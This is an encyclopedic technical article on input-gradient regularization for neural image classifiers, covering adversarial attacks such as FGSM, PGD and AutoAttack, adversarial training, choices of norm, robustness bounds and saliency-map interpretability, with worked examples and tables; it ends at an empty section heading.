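# Input-gradient regularization: training classifiers to be both robust and explainable

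## Input gradients, attacks and saliency maps

Input-gradient regularization is a method of training classifiers, which in most studies are neural networks that sort images into categories. It adds a term to the training objective that grows when small changes in the input have a large effect on the output, so training favours models that react less to such changes. Researchers have pursued it because these models ought to be harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, and their predictions ought to be easier to explain. Both aims involve the input gradient, which attackers compute to find out which pixels to alter and analysts plot to show which pixels a prediction depends on.

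### The input gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training measures the network's error on an example with correct label $y$ by the cross-entropy loss:

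$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

Ordinary training differentiates this loss with respect to the weights. The weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, has one entry per weight, and the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per input value, so for a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels it is a 28 by 28 array. A large positive entry means that brightening that pixel a little would raise the loss, and a large negative entry means that darkening it would. Backpropagation, the algorithm that applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, computes both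 gradients.

Researchers use the same name for derivatives of the loss and derivatives of an output. Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, while explanations usually show the gradient of one class's logit or probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out how the two are related:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

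When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to one and every other $p_i$ is close to zero. Every coefficient in the formula is then close to zero, so the loss gradient can be small simply because the network is confident, even where the logits change steeply with the input.

### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the change by setting a perturbation budget ε and a norm in which to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10, a set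 of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within a stated budget.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

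$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. A linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$ shows why this does so much damage. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196$m$. Random signs would typically shift the score by only about 7$m$, because most of the changes would cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM pushed a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network to 89.4%.

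The same reasoning is also an argument for penalising the gradient. To first order, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can increase the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, so shrinking those entries reduces the attacker's gain.

That argument depends heavily on the first-order approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines from an image and found considerably more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random ones. FGSM still works, but its single straight step can miss more damaging changes within the same budget.

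Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for them by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

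That view of PGD as a test turned out to be too optimistic. Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish as described above. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD had no direction to follow. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, the gradient was restored and the measured robustness was much lower and more accurate. This is an example of gradient masking, in which small harmful changes to the input exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

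Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, queries only the model's outputs and uses no gradients, which makes it valuable against gradient masking. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial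 Training Nor Purification* (2026).

The effect of an attack also depends on which model the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's weights and differentiates the target itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on another model and applies them to the target, which often works because models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues compared these attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Seven-step PGD computed on the network itself cut accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack cut it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on an ordinarily trained version. Good accuracy under attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained model is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

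### Adversarial training

The main rival to a gradient penalty is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, at each training step the trainer uses the input gradient for several PGD steps to alter a batch of images, then uses the weight gradient once to update the network on the altered batch.

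Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a form that takes less computation, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images. This cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained this way overfits to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD. Their robust CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on clean images than an ordinarily trained one, which reached 95.2%. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that adversarial training nevertheless remains one of the most successful defences.

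Adversarial training is also closely related to the gradient penalty. Replacing the inner maximum with its first-order estimate gives the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. Adversarial training with PGD searches the neighbourhood of each image, while the penalty uses only the gradient at the image itself.

### Reading the gradient as an explanation

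*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed explaining an image classifier's prediction by differentiating the score of the predicted class with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass, and displaying the result as a picture called a saliency map. Bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. Analysts commonly plot absolute values, since a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign even though the evidence is the same. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) write in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that saliency maps are still among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers.

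For an ordinarily trained network, the raw map is usually brighter near the object, but speckles cover the whole image, including plain background. Researchers have offered several explanations, which have quite different consequences for how to fix the problem.

Perhaps the gradient changes too fast from point to point to mean much at any one of them. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that the gradient at a single pixel varied widely as an image changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. The paper's method therefore averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Depth may make the problem worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reported that in networks without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer, gradients look more like white noise as layers are added.

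The architecture also adds noise to the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained speckle to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so sends the gradient back through that position alone. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so learning can't be the only cause. Filtering out the speckle barely changed how well the gradient predicted the model's response to the small perturbations they tried, but this may not hold for adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses using the gradient.

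Saturation causes the opposite error, leaving the saliency map dark where it should be bright. A feature can matter greatly to a prediction and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off and small changes to the feature no longer affect it.

The remaining possibility is that the speckle is accurate, and the network depends on pixels scattered across the image. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, set out to refute this. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise, trained a network, and found that its saliency maps highlighted the corner although nothing there could help with the task. They concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. The experiment does not establish this, because a nonzero derivative means that changing those pixels does change the score. The map may therefore describe the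 network correctly, and the network may have failed to ignore the corner. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the method.

A better way of drawing saliency maps is the remedy for speckle only if the drawing method causes it. If the speckle comes from the model, smoothing the map hides a real weakness, and the model needs to be replaced with a different one.

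### From double backpropagation to the joint hypothesis

The penalty is much older than either use. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network to do better on characters it had not met in training. They reasoned that small changes in the input should not change the output, and added a term to the training objective to enforce this. The fuller account came a year later, from Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. With the cross-entropy loss in place of their quadratic one, the objective is

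$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name describes the computation. One backward pass yields the input gradient, and a further pass differentiates the penalty on that gradient with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun worked out the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer, as Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, points out.

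The idea returned in 2017 in research on explanation. Smilkov and colleagues suggested, as future work, that training with a penalty on the size of the partial derivatives might give cleaner maps. That same year, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez published an annotation penalty, which shrinks the input gradient only where a person has marked the input as irrelevant. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes how this penalty leads to robustness. If every input is marked as irrelevant, the annotation penalty penalizes large gradients everywhere, much like Drucker and Le Cun's penalty.

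Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) then joined the two lines of work in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2018. They observed that attackers use the same raw gradients that explanation researchers were smoothing. They suggested that the need for smoothing might be a symptom of the same fault that made the models easy to attack. They hypothesized that a model trained to have smooth input gradients, with fewer extreme values, would be both more resistant to adversarial examples and more interpretable.

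These are two claims, and either could hold without the other. The robustness claim is that the penalty raises accuracy under attack. Testing it requires attacking the trained model as hard as possible within a fixed budget, with white-box access and at least one gradient-free method. Measuring the gradient is not enough, because multiplying a network's logits by a large constant nearly eliminates the loss gradient on images it classifies correctly with confidence, without changing any decision or adversarial example. Ross and Doshi-Velez relied mainly on one-step attacks, and their best results were against examples transferred from other models.

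Adversarial attacks cannot test the interpretability claim, which is that the penalised model's gradients explain its predictions better. Ross and Doshi-Velez offered a visual comparison of gradients and a pilot study in which 11 people judged adversarial examples. "Better" can mean several things, and Bhusal and colleagues distinguish sparsity, meaning that a map picks out few pixels, from stability under small changes and from faithfulness, the degree to which the map shows what the model uses. A map can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Faithfulness is the hardest to judge by eye, because a clean outline of the object looks convincing whether or not the model relies on it.

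## Choosing which gradient to penalise and in which norm

Drucker and Le Cun penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, and Ross and Doshi-Velez kept that form, but neither pair derived it from an attack. Anyone who applies the method must choose which norm of the gradient to penalise, whether to square it, and which of the network's outputs to differentiate. The attacker's budget determines the norm, as long as the changes to the input are small. The other two choices rest on weaker arguments and a few experiments.

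### The attack determines the norm

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$ at an image $x$. For a small change δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker maximises the sum on the right within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best change is the FGSM step. Each pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so the total is ε times the ℓ1 norm of $g$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. If the budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$.

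Mathematicians call the norm that appears in the answer the dual of the norm that limits the attack:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g \cdot \delta, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this with Hölder's inequality. A defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and one who expects ℓ2 attacks should penalise its ℓ2 norm.

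If the penalty is the plain dual norm of the gradient, its weight is an attack budget, in the units of whichever input the code uses to compute the gradient. Many training pipelines standardise pixels by dividing them by their standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.2, a budget of 8/255 (0.031) on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.157 in standardised units.

### A worked example

A logistic classifier with three inputs shows how good the approximation is. It computes a score $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. For a positive example, the score is also the margin $m$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If the margin is 2, the loss is 0.127 and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.119. The input gradient is that probability times $-w$, which is $(-0.238,\ 0.119,\ -0.060)$, and its ℓ1 norm is 0.417.

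An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 each and raises the second by the same amount. This cuts the margin by 0.1 × 3.5, to 1.65, and raises the loss by 0.049, compared with 0.042 under the first-order formula. At ε = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.449, more than twice the predicted 0.209.

The score in this model is linear, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the loss. As the attack reduces the margin, the loss gets steeper. At the end of the larger attack, the margin is 0.25 and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 1.53, nearly four times its starting value. In a deep network, the logits are also nonlinear in the input, which can make the error larger or smaller.

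### The link with training on attacked inputs

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used the same expansion to connect the penalty with a common way of training on attacked images. Suppose that the trainer averages the loss on a clean image and the loss on its attacked version, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM. If δ is the best attack of size ε, then

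$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_*\big) = L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_*$$

To first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty of weight ε/2 on the dual norm of the input gradient. Training on attacked inputs alone doubles the weight to ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the equivalence by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, with mixes of clean and one-step attacked images, and with seven-step PGD. They plotted gradient size, clean accuracy and vulnerability to attack against the strength of each method. The curve for each penalty nearly coincided with the curve for the matching attack. All these methods, including PGD, gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

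Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties nearly interchangeable after rescaling the penalty weights for the number of pixels. Networks with a small ℓ1 gradient norm had a small ℓ2 norm as well, and training against one kind of attack protected against the other. They explain this by suggesting that the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size, which would make the two norms proportional.

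These results apply to very small attacks. The budget in this comparison was 0.5% of the pixel range, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 3.1%, six times as large. The worked example shows how quickly a first-order prediction can worsen over such a range. In another experiment, on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient at the test images was on average only half as large as in their surroundings, the same ratio as in the logistic example at ε = 0.5. They suggested that this might be why PGD training does better in practice than one-step methods. The equivalence therefore supports the choice of norm, but it doesn't show that a penalty can replace PGD training at benchmark budgets.

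### Larger images, larger gradients

The dual norm also explains why the problem gets worse with image size. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the damage was proportional to the number of pixels, provided that the average weight stayed the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't. Standard initialisation draws a neuron's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs $d$, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. A typical weight on an input then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding up $d$ such weights gives an ℓ1 norm that grows as

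$$d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

The same growth provably holds at initialization for deep networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how those layers are arranged. It also holds for ℓ2 attacks, because the ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays constant as images get larger, while an ℓ2 budget that allows the same change per pixel grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

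The proof is for networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. It assumes that the weights are random and independent, and that half of the ReLUs are switched off independently of the weights. It does not cover networks with skip connections, and average pooling weakens the effect. In the experiments, networks with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or strided convolutions, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicted.

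Training breaks the assumption of random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information but multiplies the number of inputs by up to 64. On test images, the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong PGD training slowed this growth and eventually removed it. On training images, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without a defence. Because training-set gradients understate those on new images, it is better to monitor a gradient penalty on held-out images.

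Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, have since proved a stronger result about random convolutional networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem concerns the size of the gradient, which implies an adversarial example only if the first-order approximation holds. Daniely and Mehalel proved that the example exists: with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the network's decision. For typical inputs, the step's ℓ2 length is of the order of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the shortest possible distance, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order. Their proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth whose activations are smooth, which excludes ReLU, and whose layers do not widen much. It does not cover trained weights, for which the evidence is still experimental.

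### A small gradient is not enough

A rise in the loss matters to an attacker only if it changes the decision. Let $\ell_0$ be a loss below which the model is always right. For cross-entropy, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ works, because a lower loss means that the correct class has more than half the probability. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by dividing the loss gap, $\ell_0 - L(x)$, by the dual norm of the gradient. In the logistic example this gives 0.566/0.417, or 1.36. The true distance is 2/3.5, or 0.571, the ε at which the attack brings the margin to zero. The estimate is more than twice the true distance because the loss gets steeper as the input approaches the decision boundary.

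Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turned the estimate into a guarantee by subtracting the worst error of the first-order approximation. They define it as

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\ \|v\| \le \varepsilon} \big[L(x+v) - L(x) - v \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\big]$$

No change smaller than ε can fool the model at $x$ if

$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*} \ge \varepsilon$$

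They also give a simpler bound, which divides the loss gap by the largest gradient norm over all inputs. For the logistic model this norm is 3.5, so the simpler bound guarantees a distance of only 0.162. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1/4, so $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is at most $(3.5\varepsilon)^2/8$, and the bound with ω guarantees a distance of 0.487, which is fairly close to the true 0.571.

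The inequality gives three conditions which together are sufficient for robustness: a large loss gap, a small gradient and a small first-order error. The penalty acts directly on the gradient alone. Rescaling the weights of the logistic model, which leaves its decisions and adversarial examples as they were, shows what can go wrong with the other two:

| Weights multiplied by | Margin | ℓ1 norm of loss gradient | Loss gap | Gap divided by norm | True distance (ℓ∞) |
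|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.417 | 0.566 | 1.36 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.693 | about 870 | 0.571 |

Dividing the weights by ten cuts the gradient by more than half, but it cuts the loss gap by even more. Finlay and Oberman describe the same effect in defensive distillation, an early defence that trains with a high softmax temperature, which divides the logits by a large constant. This shrinks the gradients and pushes every prediction towards equal probabilities, so the loss gap closes. Multiplying the weights by five makes the predictions more confident. The gap is then as large as it can be and the gradient has almost vanished, but the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss is far too low. At ε = 0.5 the estimate is 0.0004, and the true rise is 0.252.

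Networks with ReLU activations can fail in the same way without any rescaling, because their gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next. A loss that is flat within 0.01 of an image and then rises with a slope of 100 has zero gradient at the image but reaches 0.693 at a distance of 0.017.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for a real network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling the error on many batches and fitting a statistical distribution of extreme values. The resulting bound is therefore not a certificate. On CIFAR-10, for a network trained with a strong penalty, it put the error rate under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 at no more than 55.3%, but their attacks reached 58.7%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate. The simpler bound, which uses the largest gradient norm in place of ω, was useless against ℓ∞ attacks because it allowed an error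 rate of 100% at every distance. Finlay and Oberman report that the penalty reduced ω along with the gradient, and they attribute this partly to computing the penalty by finite differences.

### Squared or plain norm

Taylor expansion with a fixed budget leads to the plain norm. Finlay and Oberman obtained the squared norm by changing what limits the attacker. Instead of a hard limit, the attacker pays a cost of $\|\delta\|^2/(2\tau)$, so larger changes are possible but increasingly expensive. With the first-order approximation, the attacker's best result is

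$$\max_\delta \left[g \cdot \delta - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\tau}\right] = \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|g\|_*^2$$

If the loss has a curvature of at most $C$ and $\tau < 1/C$, the same form still gives an upper bound, with $\tau/(1 - \tau C)$ in place of $\tau$. Finlay and Oberman argue that the quadratic cost has a practical advantage over a hard budget because it has no cut-off that excludes adversarial examples just outside the budget.

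The plain and squared penalties also weight images differently. If one image has a gradient norm of 1 and another has a norm of 0.1, the plain penalty is ten times as large for the first, and the squared penalty is a hundred times as large. Squaring therefore concentrates training on images with steep losses, which are mostly those the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and has little effect on the rest. It also makes the ℓ2 penalty smooth at zero, where the plain norm has a kink. But the coefficient λ is then no longer a perturbation budget, and the trainer has to find it by trial.

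A value of λ that suits one norm may not suit another. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, the undefended network had a clean error of 4.4%. With λ = 1, a squared ℓ1 penalty raised this to 9.0% and a squared ℓ2 penalty raised it to 20.3%. The ℓ1 penalty reduced error under ℓ∞ attacks of size 2/255 from 70.8% to 18.5%, and the ℓ2 penalty increased the average ℓ2 size of the smallest successful attack from 0.12 to 0.81. They tested each network only against the attack that matched its penalty, so these figures don't show how well either penalty defends against the other attack. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of squaring, and the choice between squared and unsquared penalties is mostly a matter of convenience.

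### Which output to differentiate

The gradient of the true-label loss is the usual choice, and the Taylor argument applies to it directly. Its weakness is that it nearly vanishes on confident predictions, however steep the logits are. Rearranging the earlier formula for this gradient shows what each rival class contributes:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard this weighting as reasonable because it concentrates the penalty on images near the decision boundary and on the classes that compete there. But the optimiser can also easily lower the penalty by increasing confidence, as in the last row of the table above.

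Ross and Doshi-Velez tried an alternative that they called certainty sensitivity. It replaces the true label in the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, so the penalised gradient is

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Big) = \sum_k \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\nabla_x z_k$$

This expression needs no labels, and it doesn't vanish when the network is confident. When the network is certain of class $y$, it becomes the gradient of $z_y$ minus the average gradient of all the logits. In the logistic example its ℓ1 norm is 1.33, and multiplying the weights by five raises it to 8.75, whereas the same change made the gradient of the true-label loss nearly vanish. However, the expression is zero when all the probabilities are equal, which in a two-class problem means exactly on the decision boundary.

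In Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the true-label penalty gave slightly better accuracy under FGSM than the certainty sensitivity penalty. It was sometimes more sensitive to the value of λ, while certainty sensitivity sometimes destabilised training. Using softened predictions from a previously trained network as the cross-entropy target worked about as well as using true labels, and using the model's own predicted probabilities had no apparent effect. Since FGSM takes only one step, these results are weak evidence for ranking the options.

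Penalties on the logits avoid the softmax altogether, and Ross and Doshi-Velez left them for future work. The gradient of a single logit is a poor target, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes that gradient without changing any probability. Only differences between logits matter. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko proposed in 2017, averages the squared ℓ2 norms of the gradient differences over all pairs of classes:

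$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k,h}\|\nabla_x z_h - \nabla_x z_k\|_2^2 = \frac{2}{K}\sum_k \|\nabla_x z_k - \bar g\|_2^2$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the logit gradients. The right-hand side is close to a penalty on the full Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. Penalising the squared entries of the Jacobian gives the same sum without subtracting $\bar g$, so it also restricts shifts common to all logits, which do not affect the predictions. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 per image on the standard version of ImageNet, compared with one for a loss gradient.

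Scaling up the logits increases confidence but also makes a logit penalty larger, so the optimiser cannot reduce the penalty this way. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, at higher penalty strengths, penalising the loss gradient gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which is a logit penalty. This is probably because the cross-Lipschitz penalty treats every pair of classes alike, and so uses part of the network's flexibility to flatten differences between classes that are unlikely for the input.

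The true-label loss is therefore the sensible default, provided that the trainer also tracks a measure that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. One candidate is the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit, divided by the dual norm of that gap's gradient. For all three versions of the logistic model, this ratio is 0.571, the true distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network it is only a first-order estimate of that distance, but it removes the distortion caused by the softmax.

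### How the norm shapes the saliency map

For robustness to very small attacks, ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were almost interchangeable. For explanations the norm may matter more, because gradients of the same overall size can look very different. Take an image of four pixels in two patches, the first two pixels forming one patch and the last two the other. A group norm adds up the ℓ2 norms of the patches. Three possible gradients then compare as follows:

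| Gradient | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Group norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 |

An ℓ2 penalty does not depend on how the gradient's magnitude is distributed across pixels. An ℓ1 penalty favours gradients concentrated in few pixels, wherever those are, while a group penalty favours gradients concentrated in few patches.

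Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used this to design saliency maps by choosing the attack. They let the attacker maximise the loss minus a cost $h(\delta)$. To first order, training against that attacker adds the penalty

$$h^\star(g) = \max_\delta\,[\,g \cdot \delta - h(\delta)\,]$$

which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Hard budgets and the quadratic cost are both special cases. An ℓ∞ budget yields the ℓ1 penalty. A limit of ε on the ℓ2 size of the change within each patch yields the group penalty. An attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon_1$ for free, and pays a quadratic cost beyond that, yields the elastic net, $\varepsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \varepsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$. One can thus start from the kind of map one wants and work back to the attack that produces it.

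The derivation concerns the loss gradient, but the saliency maps show the gradient of the correct class's probability. The two differ by a factor of $-1/p_y$, so they have the same pattern of bright and dark pixels. In the main experiments, Gong and colleagues used one-step attacks with explicit formulas: FGSM for the ℓ1 penalty, a normalised gradient step in each patch for the group penalty, and the sum of a sign step and an ordinary gradient step for the elastic net.

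They trained networks on ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and measured how sparse the maps were with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total. They also computed DiffROAR. For this score one trains new classifiers on images without the pixels that the map ranks highest, and others on images without the pixels it ranks lowest, and compares their accuracy. A higher score means that the map ranks useful pixels higher. A selection of their results:

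| Penalty implied by the attack | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Group, ε = 0.10 | 50.1 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Group, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

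As the theory predicts, stronger ℓ1 attacks gave sparser maps, but the sparser maps were not better at picking out useful pixels. DiffROAR was highest at the weakest ℓ1 setting and fell as sparsity rose, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the weakest setting to the strongest. The strongest group penalty scored well below standard training on DiffROAR. The evidence for grouping is also weaker than for sparsity, because the Gini index ignores where the bright pixels are, and Gong and colleagues gave no measure of how connected the maps were.

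In another test they trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, with about a tenth of the training images exchanged. The two networks' saliency maps agreed more closely after adversarial training than after standard training, and most closely with the elastic net. But on synthetic images whose informative pixels were known, the choice of norm hardly mattered. When only the features that distinguish the classes were counted as relevant, the maps labelled 88.7% of pixels correctly after standard training and 94.3% to 94.6% after the ℓ1, group and elastic-net versions of adversarial training.

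Gong and colleagues also tried adding the gradient norm directly to the ordinary training loss. To first order this is the same objective, but in the examples they show it failed to produce structured maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. The comparison is visual and covers one architecture, and Ross and Doshi-Velez had obtained visibly smoother gradients from a direct penalty on smaller networks. Training with objectives that agree to first order can still produce different networks, so the result of a direct penalty depends on how one computes and optimises it.

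## Training with the penalty: computation, activation functions and strength

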